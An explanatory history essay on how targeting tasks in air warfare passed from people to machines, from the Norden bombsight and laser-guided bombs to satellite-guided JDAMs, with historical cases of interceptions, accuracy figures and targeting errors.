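# How targeting passed from people to machines in air warfare: unguided bombs, air-to-air missiles and long-range artillery

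## The tasks in an attack and what it means to delegate one

Targeting, in air warfare and artillery, covers everything from the search for an enemy to the explosion of a warhead. Over the past century much of this work has moved from people to machines. In 1943 the bomb aimer on a daylight raid lay in the nose of a heavy bomber, watched a factory through a bombsight and released the bombs when the sight showed that they would fall on it. A fighter pilot today can fire at a symbol on a radar display, marking an aircraft perhaps twenty miles away, without ever seeing the aircraft itself.

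The fighter pilot usually still decides whether to fire, even though machines seem to have taken over targeting. The bomb aimer never decided much, because planners had picked the factory and a commander had ordered the raid before he took off. Comparing the two requires dividing an attack into seven tasks.

| Task | What it means | A heavy bomber over a factory, 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Detecting that something is there, and where | The navigator brought the aircraft to the area; the bomb aimer picked out the factory by eye |
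| Identifying | Establishing what it is and whose it is | The bomb aimer compared the ground with maps and photographs |
| Choosing | Deciding which target to attack | Planners, before take-off |
| Authorising | Giving permission to attack | The commander who ordered the raid |
| Aiming | Pointing the weapon, or timing its release, so that it will reach the target | The bomb aimer, with a bombsight that computed the release point |
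| Steering | Correcting the weapon's path after release | Nobody; the bombs fell freely |
| Detonating | Setting off the warhead | A fuze in each bomb |

*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) divides an attack using the military "kill chain" of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This division is less useful for a history of weapons because "engage" combines aiming, steering and detonating, which machines took over at different times. By 1943 machines already handled detonation and part of the aiming, but most bombs still had no steering.

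### One interception, task by task

On 26 March 1999, in the first days of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, two American F-15C fighters shot down two Yugoslav MiG-29s near the Bosnian border. The flight leader, Jeff Hwang, described the fight in unusual detail in an email to fellow F-15 pilots a few days later (*Col. Jeff “Claw” Hwang*).

The first task was to find the target. Hwang's radar showed a contact 37 nautical miles to the east, flying south at more than 600 knots. The crew of the AWACS, a large radar aircraft that watches the sky on behalf of the fighters, had not noticed it and still could not find it after Hwang reported it by radio. He had not identified the contact and did not want to cross the border, so he led his wingman away for a minute. When they turned back, the contact was again 37 miles away, but heading towards them.

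A radar echo gives a contact's position and speed but not its nationality. Hwang reasoned that the contact must have come from Yugoslavia and that no friendly offensive missions were flying at the time. Then both pilots got what he calls a good identification in their own cockpits, though he doesn't say how. The two fighters also needed clearance from the AWACS. Hwang asked for it with the proper codeword but heard nothing. With the contact inside 30 miles and closing, he decided to do without clearance, taking back the task of authorising the attack from the AWACS crew.

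Choosing a target became a separate task because the single contact was two aircraft, one trailing the other. Hwang dropped his radar lock on the first echo and went back to searching until the display separated them. To aim, he flew a course to intercept the MiGs, had the radar track the leader and pressed the button inside 16 miles, then did the same for the trailer. The missiles were AIM-120s, which carry their own radar. They steered themselves, with updates from the fighter's radar, and their fuzes detonated the warheads. Hwang first saw the trailing MiG as a dot at seven or eight miles, inside a box that his display drew around its position. He did not spot the leader until it exploded.

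The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *McDonnell Douglas F-15C Historic Double MiG Killer* credits both kills to Hwang's two missiles. Hwang says his wingman fired before him, at about 20 miles, and leaves open whose missile hit which MiG. Such uncertainty arises easily when neither pilot steers the weapon. Later in the same patrol, the wingman's radar locked on to something less than ten miles away at low altitude, again without identification. Hwang sent him to look, but he found nothing there and suspected a false lock. The pilots had relied on the radar to find a target, which it apparently did wrongly, but they still did the identification themselves.

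### Machines, other people and earlier decisions

Delegating a task means giving it to a machine, so that no person does it at the time. Hwang delegated steering and detonating entirely. He shared the task of finding the target with his radar, which detected the echoes while he moved its scan up and down and interpreted the result.

Other tasks pass from the pilot to other people rather than to a machine. The Air Force historian Haulman describes an interception over Bosnia in 1994 in which the crew of a British AWACS, flying over Hungary, detected at least six Serbian jets attacking a factory. The crew warned the jets off and called in two F-16s from a patrol further south. The F-16 pilots spotted the jets, repeated the warning and got no response. Captain Robert Wright fired an AIM-120 only once he had clearance. People with a better radar and more authority than the pilot had found the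 targets and authorised the attack. Stijger (1999), in *Dutch MiG kill*, describes a similar case from the opening of the 1999 campaign. An AWACS reported that three MiG-29s had taken off near Belgrade. One pair of Dutch F-16s picked up an approaching MiG on radar and, instead of attacking it, passed their data to a second pair, whose leader shot it down. A human partner can ask a question, refuse or, as Hwang found, fail to answer.

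People may also settle a task before the attack begins, when they design or program the weapon. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the landmine as the simplest case. Its only rule is to detonate if the weight on it lies between two values. Nobody is present to choose the victim, though people wrote the rule and buried the mine. Target-recognition software, which dates from the 1970s, is more complex but similar in principle. It compares sensor data with stored signatures of targets such as tanks, and it cannot learn a new signature after launch.

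Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that a chain of human decisions leads up to the use of any such weapon, so responsibility never vanishes. That seems right about responsibility, but a programmer decides in advance about tanks in general, whereas a pilot decides about a particular aircraft in the moment, using whatever he knows of it. A tank whose crew has surrendered still matches the signature of a tank, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that recognition software has almost no means of telling the difference.

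In practice, early decisions and delegation often go together, since the machine carries out during the attack what people decided beforehand. But people can also decide early without delegating the choice to a machine, as planners did in 1943 when they picked a factory to bomb ahead of the attack and away from it.

### Distance, guidance and sight

Firing from farther away does not by itself delegate any task to the weapon. Hwang fired from beyond visual range, too far away for a pilot to see and recognise the target (sources differ on the limit, but often put it at about five nautical miles). He still identified the target, chose it and eventually authorised the shot. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly 1,000 nautical miles and land as accurately as a laser-guided bomb dropped from a few miles away, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007), but people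 choose its target before launch. The choice of victim can also be delegated without any distance, as with a landmine, whose trigger determines the victim.

The absence of a crew on board also does not establish whether a person or a machine chose the target and gave permission to fire. In July 2026, for example, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed American aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters, fired its first AIM-120 (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*). A second type, the YFQ-42, fired one from its internal weapons bay in November (D'Urso, 2026, *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*).

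An unguided weapon is a bomb, shell or rocket whose path nobody can correct after release, so the crew must get everything right beforehand. A guided weapon corrects its path on the way, either on a person's commands or with its own sensors. With the earliest guided bombs, a man in the aircraft watched the target and steered the bomb by radio. Watts points out that once nobody is close enough to watch the target, the weapon needs either the target's precise location or some ability to search for it.

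Many guided weapons therefore carry a seeker, a sensor in the nose that detects the target and measures its direction. A passive seeker picks up what the target gives off, such as heat or noise, while an active one sends out its own signal, usually radar, and picks up the echo. A radar or seeker has achieved lock-on when it is following one target. When this happens affects how much the crew delegates. If the seeker locks on before launch, the crew has a chance to check what it is following. If the target is out of the seeker's range at launch, the seeker has to lock on in flight, and the weapon must pick out the target from whatever is in front of it.

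### In, on and out of the loop

Most writing on autonomous weapons describes the division of labour between people and machines as a loop. The Washington think tank CNAS (2015) explained two forms of it to diplomats at the United Nations. With a human in the loop, the machine takes some action, then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the machine does not wait, but a person watches and can intervene. In the third form, with the human out of the loop, the machine works alone and nobody can intervene.

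Sources use these labels differently. Boulanin and Verbruggen use "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human in the loop, while *Warfare* (2026) uses it for weapons with a human on the loop. *Warfare* also counts the US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that shoots down incoming missiles, as out of the loop, whereas Boulanin and Verbruggen put most such defences on the loop because operators supervise them. *Warfare* argues that the difference is one of degree, because a person may be watching but cannot react nearly as fast as the gun. This is fair, since the power to veto an attack is not worth much if nobody has time to use it. It also means that the category depends on the speed of the attack as well as on the weapon.

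It can also depend on a setting. The South Korean Super aEgis II, a robotic sentry gun, originally did everything from detection to firing by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes, so the manufacturer, DODAAM, added safeguards and a choice of all three modes. According to the company, every user has set the gun to wait for a human. The law does not fully explain this caution. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though officials often say it does.

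A more serious difficulty is that a person is in or out of the loop only for a particular task. Watts observes that a Sidewinder, a heat-seeking air-to-air missile, is "lethal and on its own" once it leaves the launch rail. The pilot who fired it was in the loop for choosing the target but is out of the loop for steering the missile. Any single score for the Sidewinder, such as halfway between manual and autonomous, would also fit a weapon that chose its own targets and left a person to steer, which would raise entirely different worries.

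*Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, by the analyst Paul Scharre in War on the Rocks, traced part of the confusion about autonomy to the use of that one word for three independent things, which are the relationship between person and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of decision it makes. Boulanin and Verbruggen go further and call autonomy as a general attribute of a system "imprecise, if not meaningless". Their 2017 survey covered at least 154 systems that automated some part of targeting. Of these, 50 helped an operator who kept the decision to attack, and 49 could attack without an operator. Lundgren and Wood argue that every definition should state both the level of autonomy and the function that has it. They find a machine that tracks a target after a person has identified it much less troubling than one that finds the target and hands the tracking to a person. A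 scale of autonomy can still be useful when applied to one task at a time. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon system also refers to particular tasks, since it describes a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action after activation. Governments and scholars still disagree about that definition.

### A short timeline

Watts supplies the dates from 1940 to 1999.

| Date | Event | What moved |
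|---|---|---|
| 1914–18 | Artillery crews routinely fire at targets that only an observer can see | Finding and identifying, to another person |
| 1940 | Radar stations and control rooms direct British fighters towards German raids | Finding, to radar operators and controllers |
| May 1943 | An American patrol aircraft sinks a submarine with a torpedo that homes on sound | Steering, to a machine |
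| September 1943 | German bombers sink the battleship *Roma* with Fritz X, a radio-guided bomb | Steering becomes possible for a bomb; a person does it |
| May 1945 | US Navy bombers sink Japanese ships with Bat, a radar-homing glide bomb | Steering, to a machine |
| 1965–73 | American fighters fire more than 600 Sparrow radar-guided missiles over Southeast Asia | Steering, to a machine that relies on the launching aircraft's radar |
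| 1968–72 | Laser-guided bombs enter combat and later bring down major bridges in North Vietnam | Steering, to a machine, while a person keeps a laser on the target |
| 1999 | American bombers drop JDAMs, satellite-guided bombs, on Serbian targets | Steering, to a machine that flies to coordinates from people |
| July and November 2026 | Two types of uncrewed American aircraft fire AIM-120s in tests | The pilot leaves the cockpit |

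The kinds of weapon do not follow one another neatly by date. Artillery crews stopped seeing their targets before bombers became important. Bat homed on ships by itself in 1945. The first laser-guided bombs came more than twenty years later but delegated less, because somebody had to hold a beam on the target. Laser-guided bombs had proved effective over North Vietnam by 1972, but the US Air Force did not put guided weapons at the centre of its plans for ground attack until after the Gulf War of 1991. Watts attributes the delay more to the beliefs of its fighter pilots, who prized individual skill in dive bombing, than to any immaturity in the technology.

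## Bombs: computing the release, then steering the fall

Where an unguided bomb lands depends on when it is released, and calculating that moment was the first task machines took over. Later bombs could be steered as they fell, first by radio, then by laser and satellite.

### The bomb aimer's problem

A bomb leaves the aircraft with the aircraft's own forward speed. Without air resistance, it would stay directly beneath the aircraft until impact. The aimer therefore has to release it well short of the target, at a distance that depends on how long the bomb takes to fall. The manual *Bomb Sightings March 1918* (1918) gives a rule of thumb, ignoring air resistance, that the time in seconds is a quarter of the square root of the height in feet. From 20,000 feet that comes to about 35 seconds. A bomber crossing the ground at 200 mph, or 293 feet per second, covers nearly two miles in that time.

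Small mistakes grow over such a long fall. Where the bomb lands depends on the aircraft's speed over the ground, which is its speed through the air plus or minus the wind. If the aimer misjudges the wind by 10 mph, he gets the ground speed wrong by about 15 feet per second, and after a 35-second fall the bomb lands about 500 feet from where he expected. Releasing one second late moves the impact point another 293 feet.

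Air resistance lengthens the fall and makes the bomb lag behind the aircraft. Bomb aimers called this lag "trail". According to a US Navy textbook, *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery, Volume 2*, proving grounds measured the trail and the time of fall for each type of bomb and put them into tables. The Army Air Forces Board's *Handbook for Bombardiers* (1944) then needs only two formulas:

range of the bomb = ground speed × time of fall − trail

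tangent of the dropping angle = range of the bomb ÷ altitude

The dropping angle is the angle between straight down and the line to the target at the moment of release. Suppose the tables give a fall of roughly 37 seconds from 20,000 feet and a trail of roughly 1,000 feet. At 293 feet per second, the bomb travels forward 293 × 37 − 1,000, or about 9,800 feet. Dividing by 20,000 gives 0.49, the tangent of 26 degrees, so the aimer should release when the target lies 26 degrees ahead of the vertical.

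A crosswind adds a sideways error. The aircraft has to point partly into the wind to hold a straight track, and the bomb trails behind it along its heading rather than its track, so the bomb lands downwind of the track. With a trail of 1,000 feet and a nose ten degrees off the track, the bomb lands about 170 feet to the side, so the aircraft must pass that far upwind of the target.

### The Norden bombsight

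No one could do this arithmetic by hand while flying through anti-aircraft fire. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem* lists two further difficulties. Turbulence shook any telescope fixed to the aircraft, and the bombardier (the American term for a bomb aimer) passed corrections to the pilot by intercom, which was slow and clumsy. The Norden bombsight dealt with all three problems. The US Navy had developed it to hit manoeuvring ships. *The Long Search for a Surgical Strike* (Mets, 2001) recounts that the Navy decided dive bombing would hit ships better, and the Army's airmen took over the sight for stationary targets.

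The bombardier began by using two small spirit levels to level a gyroscope, which kept the telescope steady while the aircraft moved around it. The handbook equates one bubble length with an error of 35 mils. A mil is roughly the angle that one foot makes at a distance of 1,000 feet. From 20,000 feet, half a bubble's error moved the bombs by 350 feet.

Next he set the trail and the time of fall from his tables. The time of fall controlled the speed of a spinning disc inside the sight. The disc's speed in revolutions per minute was 5,300 divided by the time of fall in seconds, so a 37-second fall meant 143. A small roller pressed against the disc and tilted the telescope's line of sight steadily back towards the vertical as the aircraft approached. The roller turned faster the further it sat from the centre of the disc.

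The bombardier then found the target in the telescope and put the crosshairs on it. At first they drifted off because the estimated ground speed was wrong. He turned a knob that moved the roller in or out until the crosshairs stayed still, which bombardiers called "killing the rate". This also measured the ground speed, which no instrument on board showed, and so solved the hardest part of working out when to release. The line of sight now moved at a rate proportional to ground speed divided by altitude, while the disc turned at a rate inversely proportional to the time of fall. The roller's distance from the centre therefore had to be proportional to ground speed × time of fall ÷ altitude, which is the tangent of the dropping angle before the deduction for trail.

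A second knob corrected for sideways drift. When the bombardier turned the sight to keep the vertical crosshair on the target, the linked autopilot turned the aircraft to match, so he was flying the aircraft for the last part of the approach. The 303rd Bomb Group, an American B-17 unit, told its lead bombardiers to have the pilot stop adjusting speed and altitude for the last 20 or 30 seconds. The sight released the bombs automatically when the line of sight reached the computed dropping angle. According to Zabecki, the bombardier then handed the aircraft back to the pilot.

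The Norden did the calculating and timing, and its autopilot did most of the steering. The bombardier still had to recognise the factory and track it, and the calculation was only as good as his tracking. In practice, most bombardiers did not track the target, because their aiming had passed to another person rather than to a machine. *Norden Bombsight*, an enthusiast's history, explains that the Army Air Forces put the best bombardier in the leading aircraft and had the rest of the formation drop when he did.

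### How often the bombs hit

According to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*, the training standard allowed a student to miss by an average of up to 230 feet from 12,000 feet, with the target in view and nobody shooting at him. Newspapers claimed greater accuracy, saying the Norden sight could put a bomb in a pickle barrel, according to the museum's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*.

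British night bombers usually could not find their targets. In August 1941 D. M. Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, reported on more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken while attacking in June and July. Of the crews who believed they had attacked their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. Over the hazy industrial Ruhr the proportion was one in ten, and on moonless nights one in fifteen. Butt's five-mile limit measures navigation. A perfect bombsight would have helped very little, because most crews were more than five miles from the target and did not know it.

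American crews bombed by day and were judged by a stricter standard. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry that reported in 1945, counted the bombs that fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Over the whole war in Europe, about 20 per cent of bombs aimed at precision targets landed within that distance, with a peak of 70 per cent in February 1945. The Survey blamed cloud, smoke, anti-aircraft fire and the need to fly in formation, which spread the bombs over a wide area. Hallion's *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare* puts the figure at only seven per cent for all Eighth Air Force bombs in the autumn of 1944, when crews often had to bomb through cloud by radar.

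A more general measure is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle, centred on the aim point, within which half the bombs fall. If the errors along and across the track are independent and follow the same bell curve, the CEP also gives the probability P that a bomb lands within any other distance R:

P = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, the exponent is −1 and P is one half, as the definition requires. If a bomb must land within 30 feet of its target and the CEP is 1,000 feet, R/CEP is 0.03, its square is 0.0009, and P is about 0.0006, or one chance in 1,600. With a CEP of 10 feet, the ratio is 3, its square is 9, and P is 1 − 1/512, or 99.8 per cent. Reducing the CEP a hundredfold therefore raises the chance of a hit about 1,600-fold.

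The formula also makes the wartime figures comparable. The Survey's 20 per cent within 1,000 feet corresponds to a CEP of roughly 1,800 feet, its best month to about 760 feet, and Hallion's seven per cent to about 3,100 feet. These are only approximations, because the bombs do not scatter independently. When a whole formation drops its bombs on one man's signal, they all miss if he picks the wrong building.

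Hallion also works out what it would have taken to get a 90 per cent chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot target with unguided 2,000-pound bombs from medium altitude.

| War | CEP (feet) | Bombs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 | 9,070 | 3,024 |
| Korea | 1,000 | 1,100 | 550 |
| Vietnam | 400 | 176 | 44 |

The number of bombs needed for a small target should be proportional to the square of the CEP. Between Korea and Vietnam, the CEP shrank by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs by a factor of 6.25, which is exactly 2.5 squared.

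Commanders made up for inaccuracy with numbers. Hallion writes that they needed 108 B-17s, carrying 1,080 men and 648 bombs, to be 96 per cent sure of two hits on a German power plant of 400 by 500 feet. Even large forces could fail. In the summer of 1944, 47 B-29s attacked the Yawata steelworks in Japan with 376 bombs, and one bomb hit the target area, 3,700 feet from the aiming point. Mets adds that B-17s usually carried many 500-pound bombs rather than two of 2,000 pounds, partly because their aim was too poor to rely on a few large bombs. In effect, planners could choose the area to bomb but not which buildings in it would be hit.

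### Computed release in jet aircraft

Fighter pilots improved on these figures by diving at the target, which shortened the bomb's fall. In the 1960s they still did the sums in their heads. A pilot set his gunsight to a fixed angle before the attack, then had to reach the planned dive angle, speed and height just as the pipper, the sight's aiming dot, crossed the target. In the US Navy's *Weapons Delivery Principles and Procedures*, an example for a 30-degree dive shows that being one degree too shallow puts the bomb 50 feet short and being ten knots too slow adds another 50 feet, so the pilot should let the pipper run 100 feet past the target before releasing. If he is ten knots too fast instead, the two errors cancel out. Pilots had to notice these errors within seconds, often under fire. Watts puts the CEP of F-105 fighter-bombers against heavily defended targets in North Vietnam at 500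 feet.

The F-16, which entered service at the end of the 1970s, had a computer that continuously calculated where a bomb would land if the pilot released it at that instant. It marked the point on the transparent display in front of him with a symbol that F-16 pilots called the "death dot". The pilot flew until the symbol lay on the target and pressed the button. On practice ranges, this system was more accurate than skilled pilots bombing by hand, and many in the US Air Force concluded that an aircraft with such a computer would do nearly as well with cheap unguided bombs as with guided ones.

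The Gulf War of 1991 showed that this conclusion had not accounted for release height. The bombing computer's error is an angle, so the miss grows with distance. Watts gives the example of a 45-degree dive with an error of five mils. A bomb released 3,500 feet above the ground is about 4,950 feet from the target along the line of sight, and misses by about 25 feet. Over Iraq, light anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-launched missiles kept aircraft high, and pilots often released at 18,000 feet. The distance was then about 25,500 feet and the miss 127 feet, not counting any error from unknown winds lower down. A 2,000-pound bomb must land within 15 to 20 feet of most targets to destroy them.

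Some of the error came from the sight and the bombs rather than the computer. According to an analysis that Hallion quotes, the pipper was two mils wide, so from 20,000 feet it covered 40 feet of ground and often hid the target. Bombs of the same type also varied in their fall by five or six mils. In the worst case, the bomb missed by 160 feet even when the pilot and the computer had both done everything right. Calculating the release better could not remove this error, so a person or a machine had to correct the bomb as it fell.

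### Steering by radio

German engineers had built such a bomb half a century earlier. Fritz X, the radio-guided weapon that sank the *Roma*, carried a flare in its tail. The aimer watched the flare from the aircraft and moved a joystick to keep it lined up with the ship, and radio signals moved the bomb's control surfaces to match. In the attack on the *Roma* and the rest of the Italian fleet, fifteen bombers carried one Fritz X each. Two hit the *Roma*, and another damaged the battleship *Italia*.

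Azon, an American bomb in use from 1944, took its name from "azimuth only". The aimer could steer it left and right but could not change how far it travelled. That suited bridges and railway lines if the aircraft attacked along their length. In Korea, American B-29s dropped two successors, Razon and the much larger Tarzon, and Hallion credits them with at least 19 bridges.

Radio command gave people the new task of steering a falling bomb. It also kept the aircraft near the target, because the aimer had to see both the bomb and the target until impact. The radar-homing Bat of 1945 did not have this limit, but it needed a target that stood out on radar, such as a ship at sea. Watts judges that these early weapons had no major influence on the course of the Second World War. There were few of them, and most targets on land were hard to follow by eye from several miles up.

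### Laser-guided bombs

A laser-guided bomb steers itself, but a person still has to mark the target. Someone points a pulsed laser at the aim point, and the light scatters upwards to a seeker in the bomb's nose, which has a detector split into four quadrants. If one quadrant receives more light than its opposite, the bomb is off line, and small fins turn it until the light is even. The bomb flies towards the laser spot and cannot recognise a bridge or a tank.

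The first version, Paveway I, was a kit that technicians fitted to an ordinary bomb. In 1968, using it took two F-4 fighters. One circled the target in a steady left bank while its crew held the laser on the aim point through the side of the canopy for the 30 seconds or so that the bomb fell. The other dived and released the bomb into a cone above the target where the seeker could detect the laser light. At 12,000 feet the cone was about 6,000 feet across, so the pilot's aim could be off by about half a mile, and the bomb's accuracy depended on the crew holding the laser.

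The bombs were accurate from the start. In the first combat trial, from May to August 1968, American crews dropped 76 of them on southern North Vietnam, and more than half scored direct hits. In 1969 they dropped 1,601 of the 2,000-pound version. Sixty-one per cent hit directly, and the 85 per cent that guided properly landed an average of 9.6 feet from the target. From February 1972 to February 1973 they dropped more than 10,500 across Southeast Asia. Of these, 5,107 hit directly and another 4,000 had a CEP of 25 feet. Watts estimates an overall CEP of 10 to 15 feet, compared with 500 feet for manual dive bombing.

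The best-known example is the Thanh Hoa bridge, a 540-foot road and rail crossing that carried most supplies from Hanoi towards the south. Between 1965 and 1968 American aircraft flew about 870 sorties against it and lost eleven aircraft without dropping a span. On 27 April 1972 cloud prevented the use of lasers, and five television-guided bombs closed the bridge but left it standing. On 13 May, in clear weather, fourteen F-4s attacked with 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 small unguided ones, and knocked the western span off its abutment. The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of laser guidance, because the guided bombs weighed 2,000 or 3,000 pounds, while the first raid in 1965 had used 750-pound bombs and missiles with a 250-pound warhead. However, heavier bombs alone would have achieved little with a CEP of 500 feet. North Vietnamese repair crews soon had trucks crossing again, and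 American aircraft had to return.

Accuracy also let commanders attack new targets. On 10 June 1972 laser-guided bombs destroyed the three generators of the Lang Chi power station without breaching the earth dam on which they stood. Unguided bombs would have posed too much risk to the dam for a commander who wanted to spare it.

Holding the beam was dangerous, because an aircraft circling predictably near Hanoi was an easy target. In 1972 a new pod called Pave Knife put the laser on a swivelling mount under the aircraft, so the man in the back seat could keep it on the target while the pilot dived and turned away. The 7th Air Force had six of these pods and planned around them when it raided heavily defended areas by day. By 1991 the F-117 stealth aircraft and the F-111F could find targets at night by their heat. Once a crew member had marked the aim point, the laser tracked it automatically,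 a task that had kept a Norden bombardier busy throughout his approach.

Unlike earlier bomb aimers, the person with the laser can steer the bomb away from the target during its fall, because the bomb follows the laser spot. He can prevent a mistake this way only if he recognises it while the bomb still has time to turn. In February 1991 laser-guided bombs hit the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad exactly where their crews had aimed them. American planners had identified the bunker as a command post. The bombs killed several hundred people who were sheltering inside. Hallion records that the political reaction stopped the strategic bombing of Baghdad for ten days.

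Laser-guided bombs made up 4.3 per cent of the tonnage that American aircraft dropped on Iraqi forces, and Hallion credits them with about 75 per cent of the serious damage to strategic and operational targets. The contrast is partly due to the choice of targets, because planners sent guided bombs against bridges and shelters, where one hit does obvious damage, and B-52s with unguided bombs against spread-out troops. The Air Force's survey of the war found that F-117 pilots had hit their aim points with nearly 80 per cent of 2,065 weapons, but government auditors, who discounted hits with poor video evidence, thought the rate might have been as low as 55 per cent. Watts observes that even the lower rate would have changed air warfare.

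### Why air forces were slow to adopt guided bombs

The US Air Force had some defensible reasons for its two decades of delay after 1972. Cloud, smoke and haze block a laser. General John Vogt, who had commanded the 1972 campaign, later took over the American air forces in Europe and argued against relying on lasers there. He recalled that during the eleven days of bombing at the end of 1972, the weather was clear enough to use them for only one eight-hour period, and he expected worse weather in Europe.

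Watts accepts the point about weather but doubts that it explains the delay. An air force that wanted guided bombs and worried about cloud would have looked for guidance that works through cloud. Cheap inertial kits, which measure the bomb's own movements and need no view of the target, passed tests in the late 1980s, but the Air Force and the Navy ignored them until after the Gulf War. No one discovered until the late 1980s that humid European air weakens laser light more than the air over Vietnam had. Watts argues that a service that took laser-guided bombs seriously would have found this out ten years earlier.

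Watts himself gives several reasons. The F-16's success on the practice range made guided bombs look like a needless expense. Commanders preferred to spend money on new aircraft, or "rubber on the ramp". Pilots identified with their aircraft rather than with the bombs it dropped. Fighter pilots also prized skill at dive-bombing, which decided their standing in the squadron, and laser-guided bombs threatened that standing. Watts admits that he only suspects this last reason. He is well placed to suspect it, having flown with such pilots and headed the Gulf War survey's work on bombing effects, but he cites no document in which a general rejects guided bombs to protect pilots' pride.

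A comparison with other weapons supports him better. American submariners took up homing torpedoes soon after 1945, and fighter pilots persisted with radar-guided air-to-air missiles through years of poor results. Their targets could manoeuvre in three dimensions, and an unguided weapon was unlikely to hit them. A bridge doesn't move, so a pilot attacking one could always believe that better aim or another raid would destroy it. On this reading, people readily gave up a task when they were plainly failing at it, but not while skill still seemed to count.

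The US Navy took longer still. In 1991 its aircraft dropped 632 laser-guided bombs to the Air Force's 8,345, partly because carriers had little room to store them. In the first months of the war in Afghanistan, from October 2001, Navy aircraft missed with about half the laser-guided bombs they dropped on air-defence targets. Watts attributes the misses to little training and an unreliable targeting pod that required the pilot to hold the laser on the aim point by hand.

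### Satellite guidance and the power of coordinates

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a tail kit for ordinary bombs, finally worked through cloud. Before release, the crew or a data link gives each bomb its target's coordinates. After release, an inertial unit tracks the bomb's movements, signals from at least four Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites correct the unit's errors, and the tail fins steer the bomb to the coordinates. The bomb has no seeker, and nobody needs to see the target or keep anything pointed at it. One aircraft can drop several bombs on several targets in a single pass. Kits bought up to 2005 cost about $21,000 each, much less than most guided weapons.

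JDAM's designers aimed for a CEP of 13 metres. Test drops in 1996 achieved 10.3 metres, and strikes in Afghanistan in 2001 and 2002 achieved six to seven. Strikes in Iraq in 2003 missed on average by less than four metres, about the length of the bomb. By the formula above, a bomb this accurate is almost certain to land within 30 feet of its aim point. But JDAM's aim point is a set of coordinates, and if those are wrong, the bomb will reliably hit the wrong place.

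Target location error is the distance between a target's true position and the coordinates the weapon receives. Watts identifies it as the largest part of JDAM's total error. The B-2 bomber reduces it by taking radar images of the target area on the way in and using them to correct the coordinates. This is one reason its bombs landed within about four metres of their targets while the official figure was still 13 metres.

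With JDAM, the decisive human act is supplying the coordinates rather than holding a crosshair on a building, as it was with the Norden. The people who supply them may be thousands of miles from the aircraft. On 7 April 2003 American intelligence heard that Saddam Hussein was meeting his sons and senior officials in a Baghdad district. Officers checked the tip and decided to act on it. An agency in the United States computed precise coordinates, planners at the air headquarters in Saudi Arabia chose a B-1 bomber and the type of bomb, and an AWACS crew read the coordinates to the bomber. All of this took 35 minutes, and four JDAMs hit the buildings twelve minutes later. Watts rightly presents the strike as a model of speed, but Saddam survived, and American soldiers captured him that December.

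Two other strikes show how coordinates go wrong. On the night of 7 May 1999 a B-2 dropped five JDAMs on a building in Belgrade that its crew and their commanders believed was a Yugoslav arms agency. It was the Chinese embassy, and the bombs killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, explained the error to Congress that July. An officer at his agency had the correct street address of the arms headquarters but no map that showed the building. He estimated its position from the house numbers on nearby streets, using a method meant for cross-country navigation, and the position he chose was the embassy's, about 300 metres from the headquarters. The reviewers checked the coordinates against lists of buildings to avoid, but the lists still had the embassy at an old address. One analyst had doubts and telephoned colleagues, but the attack went ahead. The Chinese government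 did not accept that the strike was a mistake.

By Tenet's account, every machine in this attack worked, but people at desks had misidentified the target days earlier. An error of 300 metres would have made little difference in 1944, when half the bombs landed further than that from their targets. Because these bombs were precise, the clerical mistake led to a direct hit on the wrong target. The crew, flying at night with a set of coordinates, had no good way to notice the mistake.

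The second mistake took only moments. On 5 December 2001, north of Kandahar in Afghanistan, an American air controller with a Special Forces team was directing a B-52 on to a Taliban position. He had worked out the target's coordinates on a hand-held GPS receiver when its battery died, and he put in a new one. Vernon Loeb reported in *The Washington Post* in March 2002 that the receiver was set to display its own position when it restarted, and that the controller did not realise this and passed those coordinates to the bomber. A 2,000-pound JDAM landed on his own team, killing three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. It also slightly wounded Hamid Karzai, who became the country's interim leader that month.

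Laser guidance would probably have prevented this accident, because someone would have had to point the laser at the enemy. It might not have saved the embassy, since a crew that believed the coordinates could have pointed the laser at the same building. Satellite guidance removed the last step that required a person to look at the target, and that step had caught some errors. Procedures can restore part of this check, for instance by having the controller also read out his own position so that the crew can compare it with the target's.

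### Jamming

JDAM also depends on GPS signals, which are very faint after travelling some 20,000 kilometres. A transmitter on the ground can drown them out (jamming) or broadcast imitations (spoofing). Watts wrote in 2007 that losing GPS after release had done little harm, because the inertial unit carried on alone. The unit's errors grow with time, but an ordinary JDAM falls for no more than about a minute. In the early 1990s, developers expected a CEP of about 30 metres from inertial guidance alone.

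The war in Ukraine was a harder test. In early 2023 Ukraine received JDAM-ERs, which have folding wings and glide for 40 miles or more, so a bomb may spend several minutes within reach of Russian jammers. Citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, Isabelle Khurshudyan and Alex Horton reported in *The Washington Post* in May 2024 that within weeks some of these bombs were missing by 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. The largest misses were as bad as the Eighth Air Force's bombing in 1944.

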